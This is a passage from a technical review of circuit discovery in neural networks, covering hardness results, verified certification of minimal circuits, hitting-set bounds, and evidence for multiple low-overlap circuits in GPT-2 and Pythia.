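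Adolfi and colleagues proved that many circuit questions are W[1]-hard with respect to features such as the network's depth or the circuit's size. This means that the questions are probably not fixed-parameter tractable (in the class FPT) for those features. A problem is in FPT if the fast-growing part of its running time depends only on the chosen feature. With a feature of size k = 10 and a graph of n = 32,000 edges, an FPT algorithm that takes 2ᵏ × n steps needs about 33 million, while an algorithm that takes nᵏ steps needs about 10⁴⁵. Many of the questions are also hard to answer approximately.

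Adolfi and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm for the weaker goal of finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which is sufficient and contains at least one part whose removal makes it fail. They left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find a subset-minimal circuit, whatever its size. That task can't be harder than finding the smallest circuit, because the smallest circuit is always subset-minimal. But removing parts one at a time doesn't solve it when parts can cancel each other's effects.

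These results assume that P ≠ NP and FPT ≠ W[1], neither of which has been proved. NP-hardness alone does not rule out running times such as 2^√n, but for n = 32,000 edges that is about 10⁵⁴ steps.

The hardness results also concern the worst case. They make it unlikely that one fast algorithm works for every perceptron, but the problem may be much easier for a particular trained network.

### Certifying a circuit over a whole region of inputs

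Proving a circuit minimal requires a reliable test of whether it is sufficient. The usual test runs the circuit on a finite number of inputs, so it may miss failures on other inputs. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.5) and the circuit keeps only the first term. Both output 0.4 at x = 0.4, but at x = 0.7 the network outputs 0.9 and the circuit outputs 0.7. With a tolerance of 0.1, a test at x = 0.4 would accept the circuit, although it fails elsewhere in the range from 0.3 to 0.7.

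Hadad and colleagues use neural network verification to cover such a range completely. A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a description of unacceptable outputs. It either proves that no input in the region produces such an output or reports that it couldn't. It calculates bounds on each layer's outputs and splits the region into smaller pieces when the bounds are too loose. In the example, x − 0.5 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the missing term can be as large as 0.2, and the verifier can't certify the circuit.

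Verifiers normally examine one network, so the researchers join the full network and a copy of the circuit into a single larger one. Both halves receive the same input z, and the verifier has to prove that

|f_G(z) − f_C(z)| ≤ δ

for every z in the region. Here f_G and f_C are the scores that the full network and the circuit give to the correct class, and δ is the tolerance.

A second construction covers the replacement values. The circuit receives a fixed input x, while the full network receives another input z from anywhere in a region. The parts outside the circuit take their values from the run on z. If the verifier succeeds, the circuit matches the network on x for every replacement value that the region can produce, including values that sampling might miss.

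Hadad and colleagues tested both constructions on four small image networks. Three classify objects (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB), and the fourth helps steer a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). For each group of three images, they removed parts of the network one at a time in a single pass, using either ordinary sampling or the verifier to decide whether to accept each removal. The table gives averages for the input test, with zero ablation.

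| Network | Parts | Size with sampling | Sampled circuits that hold over the region | Size with verification | Time with verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Most circuits that passed the sampled test failed on some input close to the images used to find them. Adding one to three parts was usually enough to prevent this. The sampled searches took less than a second.

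When replacement values could vary within a region, the verified circuits for CIFAR-10 kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters and took 90 minutes each, so the guarantee applies to nearly the whole network. On MNIST, the verified circuits averaged 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 under zero ablation. A guarantee that covers infinitely many replacement values can therefore come with a smaller circuit. The region may not include zero, so a circuit that passes the verified test could still fail under zero ablation.

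Each guarantee covers only small neighbourhoods around a few images, not a whole task such as recognising digits. The MNIST network has 10,479 parameters, and GPT-2 Small has about ten thousand times as many. Hadad and colleagues describe transformers as a major challenge for current verifiers.

### When removing one part at a time is enough

Hadad and colleagues keep the test for sufficiency separate from the search, so they can combine the verifier with searches for different levels of minimality. They call a circuit locally minimal if every part is individually necessary. The last column shows their methods applied to a network of 72 parts.

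| Grade | Search | Tests for 72 parts |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Binary search | 7 |
| Locally minimal | Repeated passes of single removals | At most 2,628 |
| Subset-minimal | One pass, if the criterion is monotonic | 72 |
| Smallest | Blocking sets, if the criterion is monotonic | Up to 5 × 10²¹ |

The binary search puts the parts in order and removes the first half. If the rest is sufficient, it removes more, and otherwise it removes less. It stops where removing the next part would make the remainder insufficient. This is fast but can leave many unnecessary parts. Suppose a network has eight parts and needs only the second. The search tries removing the first four, the first two and then the first one, and returns parts 2 to 8. Six of these seven parts are unnecessary.

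A single pass yields a subset-minimal circuit if the criterion is monotonic, meaning that adding parts never makes a sufficient circuit fail. Hadad and colleagues prove that a verified criterion is monotonic under two conditions. First, the region that supplies the replacement values must contain the region of inputs on which the circuit is tested. Second, the permitted replacements must include combinations that take some parts' values from one input in the replacement region and other parts' values from another.

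Adding a part to the circuit can't increase the largest error. Outside the circuit, the part can take any permitted value, including the correct one. Adding it fixes it at the correct value, which removes some possible outcomes and creates no new ones.

The second condition is demanding. Hadad and colleagues describe a network that computes v₁ − v₂ + v₃, where all three units equal the input x for any x between 0 and 1. The network therefore outputs x. Suppose a circuit has to match this exactly:

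- **Zeros:** {v₃} outputs x and passes, but {v₁, v₃} outputs 2x and fails. The criterion is not monotonic.
- **Values from one other input z:** {v₃} still passes, because z − z + x = x. But {v₁, v₃} outputs x − z + x, which is wrong whenever z differs from x, so the criterion is still not monotonic.
- **Values from separate inputs z and w:** {v₃} now outputs z − w + x and fails. Only the full network passes, so the criterion is monotonic.

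In the first two cases, removing units one at a time keeps all three and misses the smaller circuit {v₃}. In the third case, it also keeps all three, but this is correct because the stricter criterion rules out {v₃}, which makes the search reliable.

The construction with a second input corresponds to the middle case, because all the replacement values come from the same z. Anyone who uses it has to establish the second condition separately before calling the result subset-minimal.

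### Proving that no smaller circuit exists

Monotonicity also lets researchers prove that a circuit is the smallest sufficient one without trying every alternative. Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, groups of parts whose removal makes the full network fail. Every sufficient circuit must contain at least one part from each blocking set. If it had no parts from one of these sets, it would lie among the parts that remain after removing that set. By monotonicity, those remaining parts would also be sufficient, which contradicts the definition of a blocking set.

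The smallest circuit is therefore the smallest set that includes at least one member of every blocking set. Computer scientists call this a minimum hitting set. Finding one is also NP-hard in general, but existing solvers can often do it quickly.

In the earlier example, five edges contribute 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, and the pass mark is 6. Removing one or two edges leaves at least 6, so no blocking set has fewer than three edges. Of the ten groups of three, all except {2, 2, 2} are blocking sets. No single edge belongs to all nine, and {3, 3} is the only pair that includes a member of each. Since {3, 3} passes, it is the smallest sufficient circuit.

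Even if the search stops early, it gives a lower bound on circuit size, because the smallest hitting set for the blocking sets found so far can't be larger than the smallest circuit. If a search that takes less compute finds a circuit whose size equals this bound, that circuit must be one of the smallest.

Hadad and colleagues tried this on 50 MNIST images, with blocking sets of up to three neurons. Some circuits from the single-pass search matched the lower bound, and in some runs the hitting set itself passed the verified test. A network of 31 neurons has 4,991 subsets of one to three neurons, but more than two billion subsets in total. At about 20 seconds per test, roughly the rate in the MNIST input experiment, testing the small subsets one after another would take 28 hours, and testing every subset would take about 1,300 years.

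### A stable circuit need not be minimal

A guarantee can also apply to the search instead of the circuit's behaviour. Changing a few of the examples used for discovery can produce a different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by deleting examples at random, running an ordinary discovery algorithm on the rest, and repeating this many times. The method certifies a part as "in" if more than a fraction τ of the runs select it, and as "out" if more than τ reject it. Otherwise it abstains and leaves the part out of the circuit.

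The guarantee covers any r additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

and p is the probability of deleting each example. With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. The random deletion removes all five changed examples with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59, and then the changes can't affect the run. They can therefore alter the result in at most 41% of runs. A part that more than 95% of runs selected would still be selected by more than 54%. So five changes can't reverse the majority's verdict, although by this argument a new run with the same threshold could abstain.

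The method does not test whether the circuit needs the part. If the discovery algorithm always selects a useless part, the method will certify it as "in". In the network with two copies of its input, an algorithm that always picks A would get a certificate for {A}, even though {B} works just as well. An algorithm that chose between them at random would select each in half of the runs. The method would then abstain on both, leaving an empty circuit that is insufficient.

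The certified circuits were often smaller than the uncertified ones, and in image models their accuracy on new kinds of images was up to 56% higher. In GPT-2 Small, they used up to 80% fewer edges, with equal or better accuracy. This is evidence that many of the uncertified circuits were far from minimal, but it doesn't show that the certified ones are minimal.

### Looking for the whole family

If several circuits are subset-minimal, a search that returns only one is incomplete. Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, train a model to propose all of them. Their example is a server that fails if its power supply fails, if both of its disks fail, or if one disk and the CPU fail. The last condition covers two cases, one for each disk, so there are four minimal causes. Someone who wants to prevent the next failure needs to know all four.

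In reinforcement learning, a model proposes answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Rewarding every sufficient set equally doesn't discourage useless parts, while rewarding smaller sets more trains the model to propose only the smallest. Tsui and colleagues prove that any reward based only on a proposal and whether it passed will, for some problems, miss some minimal sets or include sets that aren't minimal.

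They instead reward proposals in groups. Under monotonicity, any set that contains a passing set also passes, so a passing proposal covers every set that contains it. Each proposal's reward is the coverage the group would lose without it. Suppose the group for the server example consists of {power}, {power, disk 1} and {disk 1, disk 2}. Together they cover 10 of the 16 possible combinations of faults. Without {power} the group would cover 6, without {disk 1, disk 2} it would cover 8, and without {power, disk 1} it would still cover 10. If all combinations count equally, the reward is therefore 4 for {power}, 2 for {disk 1, disk 2}, which is larger but still minimal, and 0 for {power, disk 1}, which is redundant.

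Tsui and colleagues tested the method on logic formulas, on the conditions for a chemical reaction that joins carbon fragments (Suzuki–Miyaura coupling), and on circuits in the language model Qwen3-1.7B. On logic problems small enough that they could list every minimal set, the method found most of these sets within a fixed number of attempts. Methods that rewarded each proposal separately found at most a quarter.

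The evidence is weaker for the language model, where the patching test isn't always monotonic. There, Tsui and colleagues counted a circuit as minimal if removing any single part made it fail, which establishes only local minimality. They point out that accepting any set that contains a sufficient circuit would restore monotonicity without changing the minimal circuits, but applying that criterion means searching through subsets again.

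Even a perfect method might have too many minimal circuits to list. Depending on the criterion, a network of 31 parts could have up to about 300 million of them, because that is the largest number of subsets one can choose without any containing another.

The family also changes with the graph, the ablation and the tolerance. In the network v₁ − v₂ + v₃, the smallest circuit is {v₃} if removed units are set to zero, but it includes all three units if their replacement values vary separately. If the graph treats v₁ and v₂ as a single node, that node always outputs 0, so {v₃} is sufficient under either ablation. Even when the graph, ablation and tolerance are fixed, proving that one circuit is subset-minimal doesn't rule out other subset-minimal circuits. The five-edge network, for example, has both {2, 2, 2} and {3, 3}.

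## Twenty low-overlap circuits for one task in GPT-2

A second sufficient circuit for a task is enough to refute the claim that the first is unique. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (ICML 2026), Xi Chen, Mingyu Jin and colleagues found one circuit for a task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. On the indirect object task, they obtained two circuits that choose the right name every time and share only 4.1% of their edges.

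### Learning a circuit that runs by itself

The search extends DiscoGP, a mask-learning method that Yu, Niu and colleagues introduced in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2025). They call a circuit a "sheaf" if it can do the task with everything else set to zero. They think that a circuit is rarely worth finding if it can't operate alone, and that mean and resample ablation leave too much information in the removed edges. On the indirect object task, the values from a counterfactual prompt had a cosine similarity of 0.996 with the originals, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

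An ablation can change the answer even when the similarity is high. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a similarity of 0.9998, but their second numbers, which might encode the choice of name, have opposite signs.

DiscoGP can remove both edges and weights, but *All Circuits Lead to Rome* uses it only for edges. Each edge e has an adjustable number l_e. At every training step, the method adds random noise to l_e and keeps the edge if the result is positive. The probability of keeping it is σ(l_e) = 1/(1 + e^(−l_e)), which is 50% for l_e = 0 and 95% for l_e = 3. A yes-or-no decision has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of a smooth approximation. The goal is to minimise

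L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap

where the λs set how much each term counts:

- **L_fidelity** = −Σ log p(ŷ|x), summed over the prompts x. Here ŷ is the full model's answer and p is the circuit's probability for it. The term is small when the circuit gives the same answers with confidence.
- **L_sparsity** = (1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed over all |E| edges. This is the expected fraction of edges kept.
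- **L_complete** compares the complement's answers with guessing. For two names it is −½ log p(Mary) − ½ log p(John) on each prompt, where p now refers to the model without the circuit. It equals 0.69 if both names have a probability of 0.5, and 1.20 if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.
- **L_overlap** = (1/|E|) Σ σ(l_e), summed only over edges that an earlier search selected.

The last term penalizes reusing edges but doesn't forbid it, so an edge the task needs can appear in every circuit.

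The third term trains the circuit to pass the complement test, so passing it is weaker evidence than passing a test not used in training. The term can also reward edges that the circuit doesn't need, as long as removing them disrupts the rest of the model.

### Two circuits, then twenty

Circuit A has 1,158 of GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,500 edges, circuit B has 1,289, and they share 96. The model picks the right name on 46.2% of prompts without A and 45.8% without B, both slightly worse than guessing.

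A and B share twice as many edges as chance predicts, despite the penalty. Their overlap is 4.1%, which the paper describes as close to chance, but two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9%. A and B also use many of the same components. Each involves about 70% of the graph's nodes, and their overlap in nodes is 64.2%. The paper argues that the circuits still differ in how information flows between components and in how their edges are distributed across the layers.

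Overlap depends heavily on this choice of unit. In one comparison in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, circuits for different tasks in the Gemma-2 models had an overlap of at least 0.62 when they consisted of whole components. When circuits consisted of neurons, the overlap was at most 0.12 in every model.

The paper repeats the search on other tasks. One is completing Python documentation, and the rest test grammar, for example whether "Margaret is describing" continues with "herself" or "himself", and whether "This woman sees these" continues with "eyes" or "eye". For each task, the paper also runs 20 searches with the penalty and 20 without, and counts the edges that all 20 circuits in each set share.

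| Task | Accuracy of the pair | Overlap of the pair | Edges in all 20, no penalty | Edges in all 20, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 20 | 11 |
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 96.8%, 92.6% | 5.1% | 50 | 37 |
| "Herself" or "himself" | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 21 | 15 |
| "Herself" or "themselves" | 98.0%, 91.3% | 5.3% | 26 | 10 |
| "These eyes" or "these eye" | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 17 | 17 |
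| The same, irregular nouns | 100%, 99.0% | 6.2% | 19 | 9 |
| The same, with an adjective | 98.5%, 97.0% | 7.5% | 23 | 22 |
| The same, with both | 100%, 99.0% | 6.4% | 33 | 25 |
| Docstring | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 39 | 18 |

The first two circuits in each list of 20 penalised searches overlap by 12% to 18%, depending on the task, compared with 18.5% to 26.4% for pairs from two random seeds without the penalty. Yu and colleagues, who also removed weights, found overlaps of 15% to 21% between circuits for different grammar tasks. Two circuits for the same task can therefore overlap in their edges about as much as circuits for two related tasks, so overlap is a poor guide to whether two circuits perform the same task.

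For the indirect object task, the 20 penalised circuits average 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they cover 7,382 edges, but all 20 share only 11 of them (0.15%). The paper concludes that repeated searches do not converge on a common core, and that failed runs can't explain the variety because even the worst circuit scored 98.8%.

The 0.15% is misleading because the ratio of shared edges to total edges can only stay the same or fall as circuits are added. If 20 circuits all contained the same 100 essential edges, and each also had 850 edges of its own, the shared edges would be only 0.6% of the total. The real circuits also overlap more than random sets of edges of the same sizes, which would almost certainly have no edge common to all 20 and would cover about 14,300 edges instead of 7,382.

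The 11 shared edges alone also reach over 90% accuracy. If the threshold for sufficiency is 90%, all 20 circuits therefore contain the same much smaller sufficient circuit, so none is subset-minimal. The low overlap comes largely from about 900 other edges that vary from run to run. Those edges matter if the threshold is 99%, and the circuits may then be real alternatives.

The complement tests also suggest that A and B are not independent mechanisms. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges and about 30,000 others, but the model fails. By contrast, in the network with two copies of its input, removing one copy leaves the other working. Either B needs some of the 96 edges it shares with A, or the other remaining edges outweigh its effect on the output. Running B alone without the 96 shared edges would help distinguish these explanations.

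The same pattern appeared in Pythia-160M, another small language model, though the circuits were weaker. On the indirect object task, the penalised circuits averaged 2,215 edges and 79.6% accuracy, and 39 edges appeared in all 20.

### Changing the order of the search, or the names

ACDC has no penalty term, so its runs used the same threshold but visited the attention heads within a layer in different orders. With counterfactual values in the removed edges, the circuits averaged 353 edges and 90.8% accuracy, and shared 174 edges. With zeros, they averaged 2,195 edges and 87.5% accuracy, but shared only 302. About half of a typical circuit therefore did not depend on the order in the first case, and about one seventh in the second.

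They changed only the names in the prompts for edge attribution patching, which scores edges by their gradients. The more edges they kept, the less the circuits overlapped. They argue that a privileged mechanism should not depend on whether the prompt is about John and Mary or Alice and Bob.

That would be a fair requirement for a reliable search, but these circuits performed relatively poorly at the task. Small changes in noisy scores can also reorder edges of similar importance. So the experiment is better evidence of an unstable method than of several mechanisms in GPT-2. The ACDC result is stronger because its circuits do most of the task, although nobody has shown that they are subset-minimal.

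### A path of three edges

The authors next tested every subset of the 11 shared edges, and found three edges that achieve 86.7% accuracy on their own:

- **e₁** runs from the input to the first MLP block.
- **e₂** runs from that block to the values of head 7 in layer 10, counting from 0.
- **e₃** runs from that head to the output.

A head's queries and keys determine where it attends, and its values determine what it passes on. In this circuit, the head's queries and keys receive only zeros, so it attends equally to every position up to its own. Wang and colleagues classed this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the scores of names it attends to. Since the subject appears twice and the indirect object once, equal attention would lower the subject's score about twice as much as the indirect object's, leaving the indirect object with the higher score.

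This explanation is an inference from the wiring, and measuring both names' scores would test it. If it is right, the circuit performs the task in a way the intact model does not. In the intact model, the head attends mainly to the indirect object and works against the right answer.

Every edge in the circuit is necessary, because removing any one cuts the only path from input to output. The circuit is therefore subset-minimal at a pass mark of, say, 80%. It may not be the smallest, since the search covered only the 11 shared edges. But a smaller circuit would have to bring the names to the last position, which only an attention head can do, so it would need one edge from the input to the head's values and another from the head to the output. A search for such a circuit would have only 144 heads to try.

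The authors also removed the three edges from the full model and kept everything else:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| e₁ | 99.9% |
| e₂ | 99.9% |
| e₃ | 99.8% |
| e₂ and e₃ | 31.6% |
| e₁ and e₃ | 31.4% |
| e₁ and e₂ | 31.3% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Accuracy stays high when any one of the three edges is removed, but falls when any two are. If the edges formed a simple path, removing one would break it, so removing a second should do no further damage. Accuracy would then fall at the first removal if the model depended on the path, or stay high even without all three edges if another pathway could replace it.

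At least some of the edges must therefore have other functions too. Accuracy could then collapse suddenly even if the effects of removing edges on the correct name's lead simply add up. Suppose the lead starts at 10 points and each removal lowers it by 6. It falls to 4, then −2, then −8, so accuracy changes only at the second removal. The first edge plausibly has other functions, because the first MLP block feeds almost every later component.

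The result for e₂ and e₃ is harder to explain. Once e₃ is removed, the head can affect the output only through the MLP block in its own layer and the components of the last layer. Yet removing e₂ as well lowers accuracy from 99.8% to 31.6%, which is well below guessing and means that the damaged model picks the subject more often than not. That is a large effect for such an indirect route, so the experiment is worth replicating with logit differences reported.

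The authors conclude that none of the three edges is indispensable, and the table supports this for single removals from the full model. But each pair of these edges is a blocking set in the sense of the earlier proof. If adding edges could never harm a circuit, every sufficient circuit would have to contain at least two of the three. Zero ablation does not guarantee that adding edges is harmless, but the search results support the same conclusion. Removing the three edges from the penalised circuits lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%, and DiscoGP found no circuit above 80% when the authors banned all three from the start.

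### Splitting the task into two templates

Splitting the task into its two templates changed the result. In one template the indirect object comes first, as in the example about Mary and John, and in the other the subject does. With all three edges banned, a search on either template alone still found a circuit with less than 3.5% of the edges, which the paper describes as highly functional. The paper infers that the three-edge core only seems indispensable because the usual task combines both templates.

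But each template alone is an easier task. If the subject always comes first, the rule "give the second name" is always right. The rule fails when the indirect object comes first, so it scores 50% on an equal mixture. A circuit could therefore succeed on one template without detecting which name occurs twice. The three-edge circuit may be hard to replace on the mixture because counting mentions works in either order.

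Testing each circuit on the other template would show whether it relies on such a shortcut. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports a similar test of circuits chosen by gradient scores. A circuit found on subject-first prompts had a faithfulness of 0.12 on those prompts and −0.25 on prompts with the indirect object first. But as reported earlier, a circuit found on indirect-object-first prompts also did better on subject-first prompts than on its own, which a simple position rule would not predict. All these scores are too low for us to infer much about circuits that do the task well.

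### Why there might be many circuits

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect low-overlap circuits. If each edge adds a fixed amount to the output, a circuit's output is the sum of its edges' contributions. There can be far more sets of edges than distinguishable sums, so different sets can produce indistinguishable outputs.

Suppose ten edges each add between 0 and 1 to a margin. There are 252 possible circuits of five edges, each with a margin between 0 and 5. Rounded to the nearest 0.1, these margins can take only 51 values, so at least five circuits must round to the same value. The margins of those circuits differ by at most 0.1.

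For the general case, let E be the number of edges, s the number in each circuit, and B the most that an edge can change any score. Let D be the number of scores to match, which is the number of prompts times the scores per prompt. Rounding each score to steps of δ allows at most

K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

different results, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If the number of circuits, C(E, s), is larger than K, at least two circuits agree on every score to within δ.

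Counting can also show that two circuits with the same rounded result have little overlap. Let V be an upper bound on how many other circuits overlap with any given circuit by more than a limit τ. If C(E, s)/K is greater than 1 + V, then more than 1 + V circuits share some rounded result, so at least two of them overlap by τ or less.

The last step connects scores to accuracy. Suppose the model's top answer always leads by at least γ, and a circuit changes each score by less than γ/2. The lead then shrinks by less than γ, so the top answer stays the same and the circuit has exactly the model's accuracy.

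The argument depends on three assumptions that may not hold in GPT-2. The first is that each edge contributes an approximately fixed amount. That is reasonable for small changes to the full model, but these circuits leave out about 97% of its edges.

Second, the circuits must outnumber the possible results, which grow exponentially with the number of scores, D. In the example with ten edges, a second prompt raises the number of possible results from 51 to 2,601, so 252 circuits no longer guarantee a match. Each head or MLP block counts as one edge in the proof, so GPT-2 Small has 12 × 13 = 156 edges and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. Even if each score could take only two values, 78 prompts with two scores each would allow 2¹⁵⁶ results. Matches may still be common because real scores are related to each other, but the counting argument no longer proves that they exist.

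Third, the counting shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and they could be equally wrong. The claim that their scores are close to the full model's is a separate assumption. The theorem explains how low-overlap circuits could arise, but the evidence that GPT-2 has them comes from the experiments.

### Did the search find these circuits or build them?

Accuracy on a choice between two names is a coarse measure. A circuit that gives "Mary" a probability of 0.002 and "John" 0.001 counts as correct, even if the full model gives "Mary" a probability near 1. DiscoGP's loss favors confident answers, and Yu and colleagues reported a KL divergence of only 0.020 for their indirect object circuits. But those searches removed weights as well as edges and had no overlap penalty, so the evidence that A and B are equivalent is still their accuracy.

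The strictness of the measure clearly matters for Edge Pruning, the mask-learning method whose circuits, as reported earlier, overlapped more when its target was the full output distribution instead of the task answer. The number of edges that all runs share also rose:

| Task and training target | Average edges | Edges in all runs | Lowest overlap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, task answer | 320 | 35 | 0.064 | 98.7% |
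| Indirect object, full output | 499 | 226 | 0.340 | 97.0% |
| Docstring, task answer | 1,749 | 329 | 0.109 | 99.8% |
| Docstring, full output | 3,428 | 1,570 | 0.344 | 88.3% |

The larger circuits would overlap more by chance, but only by about 0.3 percentage points on the first task and three on the second. The paper argues that matching the full output makes the search keep edges that preserve general properties of the output, not the computation for the task, so the circuits only seem more stable. This is plausible for some edges. But if the aim is to explain how the model behaves on these prompts, the explanation should cover how strongly it prefers a name. Even with an overlap of 0.340, most of the edges in the least similar pair belong to only one circuit, so the stricter target reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it.

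Edge Pruning also helps answer a second objection, that zero ablation puts the model into unusual states, such as the three-edge circuit's equal attention. Edge Pruning fills removed edges with counterfactual values and can still produce circuits with an overlap of 0.064, so zero ablation alone can't explain the low overlaps.

Because mask learning gives each of 32,500 edges a separate switch, it may assemble a computation from parts that never work together in the intact model. Conmy and colleagues' experiments with reset weights already pointed to this risk. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* does not report the natural control, which is to run the penalised search on a GPT-2 with random weights and the right names as targets. If that search also found accurate circuits of about 1,000 edges, 100% accuracy in the trained model would be much weaker evidence that the model uses the circuits found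 there.

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) compares circuits with random ones of the same size. This rules out chance as the explanation for a circuit's performance, but not a search powerful enough to find a circuit in any network. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) uses untrained networks as a control, but for features (internal signals with a readable meaning) rather than circuits. In untrained versions of two language models, none of 175 candidate features met the threshold for discovery. In an untrained version of a third, 11 did, so a search can produce false positives even in an untrained model.

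The authors distinguish their circuits from the backup heads of the original indirect object study, which take over only after damage. They argue that their circuits are all present and active when the model runs normally. But nearly every edge carries some signal then, and the accuracy scores come from models with about 97% of the edges switched off. The complement tests start from the full model, but the search trained the circuits to pass them, and removing about 1,000 random edges might also do serious damage.

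A more direct test would keep the model intact and patch in values from a prompt with the names swapped, first along the edges only circuit A uses and then along the edges only circuit B uses. If each patch changed the answer, both circuits would be contributing to it in the intact model.

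## Different circuits, same computation? Copying in Pythia and 15,840 analyses of GPT-2

Two circuits may share few edges because they compute different things, or because the search picked different edges from an interchangeable set. In June 2026, Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that interchangeable edges explained the differences they found in Pythia, a family of open language models. In August, Ajay Pravin Mahale reported in *Explanation Multiplicity* that circuits from GPT-2 Small barely overlap and also succeed on different prompts, which he took as evidence that they are not functionally equivalent.

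### Seventy-five circuits for copying

In the Pythia study, the model has to continue a repeated sequence. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, so the correct next word is the target. Because the words' meanings don't matter, researchers can change the words without changing the task.

Bayat Makou and colleagues built prompts from four bands of words, grouped by how often they occur in Pythia's training data. Within a band, the most common word is about 3.5 times as frequent as the rarest. A fifth condition, the control, mixes all four bands. For five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they drew three sets of prompts per condition and ran ACDC on each set, which gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits.

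Ablating any of these circuits left the model with at most one right answer in 225. The table shows how much the circuits overlap and how accurate they are on prompts from their own condition and from the other four.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
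| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

The 70M model does the task poorly even when intact. In the other four, circuits work almost as well on other words as on the words used to find them. Two ACDC searches on the same frequency band select edges that differ nearly as much as those from searches on different bands, so the band has little effect on which edges are selected. In the 1.4B model, only 21–27% of edges recur in all three searches on a band. Yet across the five models, circuits were on average 99–102% as accurate on prompts from another draw as on the prompts used to find them.

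In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rare words. This result looks like specialisation, but the rare-word circuits may simply be better circuits. They did slightly better on common words than the common-word circuits, which averaged 90.7%, and they are larger, with about 2,500 edges compared with 2,100. A second task, in which the model chooses "is" or "are" to agree with a subject, supports this explanation. Circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger on that task, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

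The circuits are therefore not fully interchangeable. On rare words, the circuits found on common words score about 11 points lower than the circuits found on rare words. But this gap seems to reflect a difference in circuit quality rather than separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

### The edges that most circuits share

Bayat Makou and colleagues define a strict core, the edges that appear in the circuits for all five conditions. Alone, this core recovers 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. In the 1.4B model, adding edges from one condition's circuit to the core raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that condition and 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by one point.

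The researchers describe the added edges as unique to one condition, but the experiment probably added all of a circuit's edges outside the strict core. In all five models, the gain is within a percentage point of the entire gap between the strict core and the complete circuit, yet the researchers also report that edges unique to one condition contribute almost nothing once the widely shared edges are in place. If it did add all the edges outside the core, the experiment mostly repeats the finding that complete circuits transfer and doesn't separately test the unique edges. The unique edges do look like noise, though, since only about 1% of them appear in all three draws.

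A less strict core contains the edges found in at least three of the five conditions. In the four larger models, it closes at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the complete circuit. The earlier network with two copies of its input shows why the two cores can perform so differently. Suppose four of five searches keep only copy A and the fifth keeps only copy B. The majority core works because it contains A, but the strict core fails because neither copy was kept in all five searches.

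In that network, the majority core would work however the five searches divided, because at least three must find the same copy. Its success would not mean that the network relies more on one copy. With three copies, the searches could split 2–2–1, and the majority core would fail. The result in Pythia therefore suggests that the searches had few alternatives to find or were more likely to find some than others, but it doesn't show that the model has only one pathway.

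### Which connections the test keeps

The strict core's low score depends on how the researchers evaluate it. Suppose head A sends its output to B, C and D, and the circuit contains only the edge from A to B. Head E also feeds D, but none of E's edges are in the circuit. There are two ways to run this circuit:

| Connection | Edge-level evaluation | Source-level evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| A → B (selected) | Original value | Original value |
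| A → C | Counterfactual value | Original value |
| A → D | Counterfactual value | Original value |
| E → D | Counterfactual value | Counterfactual value |

Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges, while source-level evaluation keeps all of a node's outgoing edges if at least one of them is selected. In Pythia-1.4B, a head in the first layer has 392 outgoing edges (to 16 heads and an MLP block in each of 23 later layers, and to the output), so source-level evaluation keeps all 392 even if the circuit uses only one.

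In this model, the strict core's accuracy is about 12% at edge level and 97% at source level, a gap of 85 percentage points. The strict core's gap in the 70M model is 22 points. The complete 1.4B circuits already score 88% at edge level, so source-level evaluation could add at most 12 points.

Source-level evaluation can also hide a difference between circuits. If one circuit contains only A → B and another only A → C, they run identically at source level. The test is reasonable for a claim that certain heads are enough when all their outgoing connections are intact, but a claim about particular connections needs the edge-level test.

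### Same function or same mechanism?

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested the intact models. At the last word of a prompt, they replaced the residual stream with its value from a prompt in another band, and checked whether the model gave the other prompt's answer. Each of the four larger models did so at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. The success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

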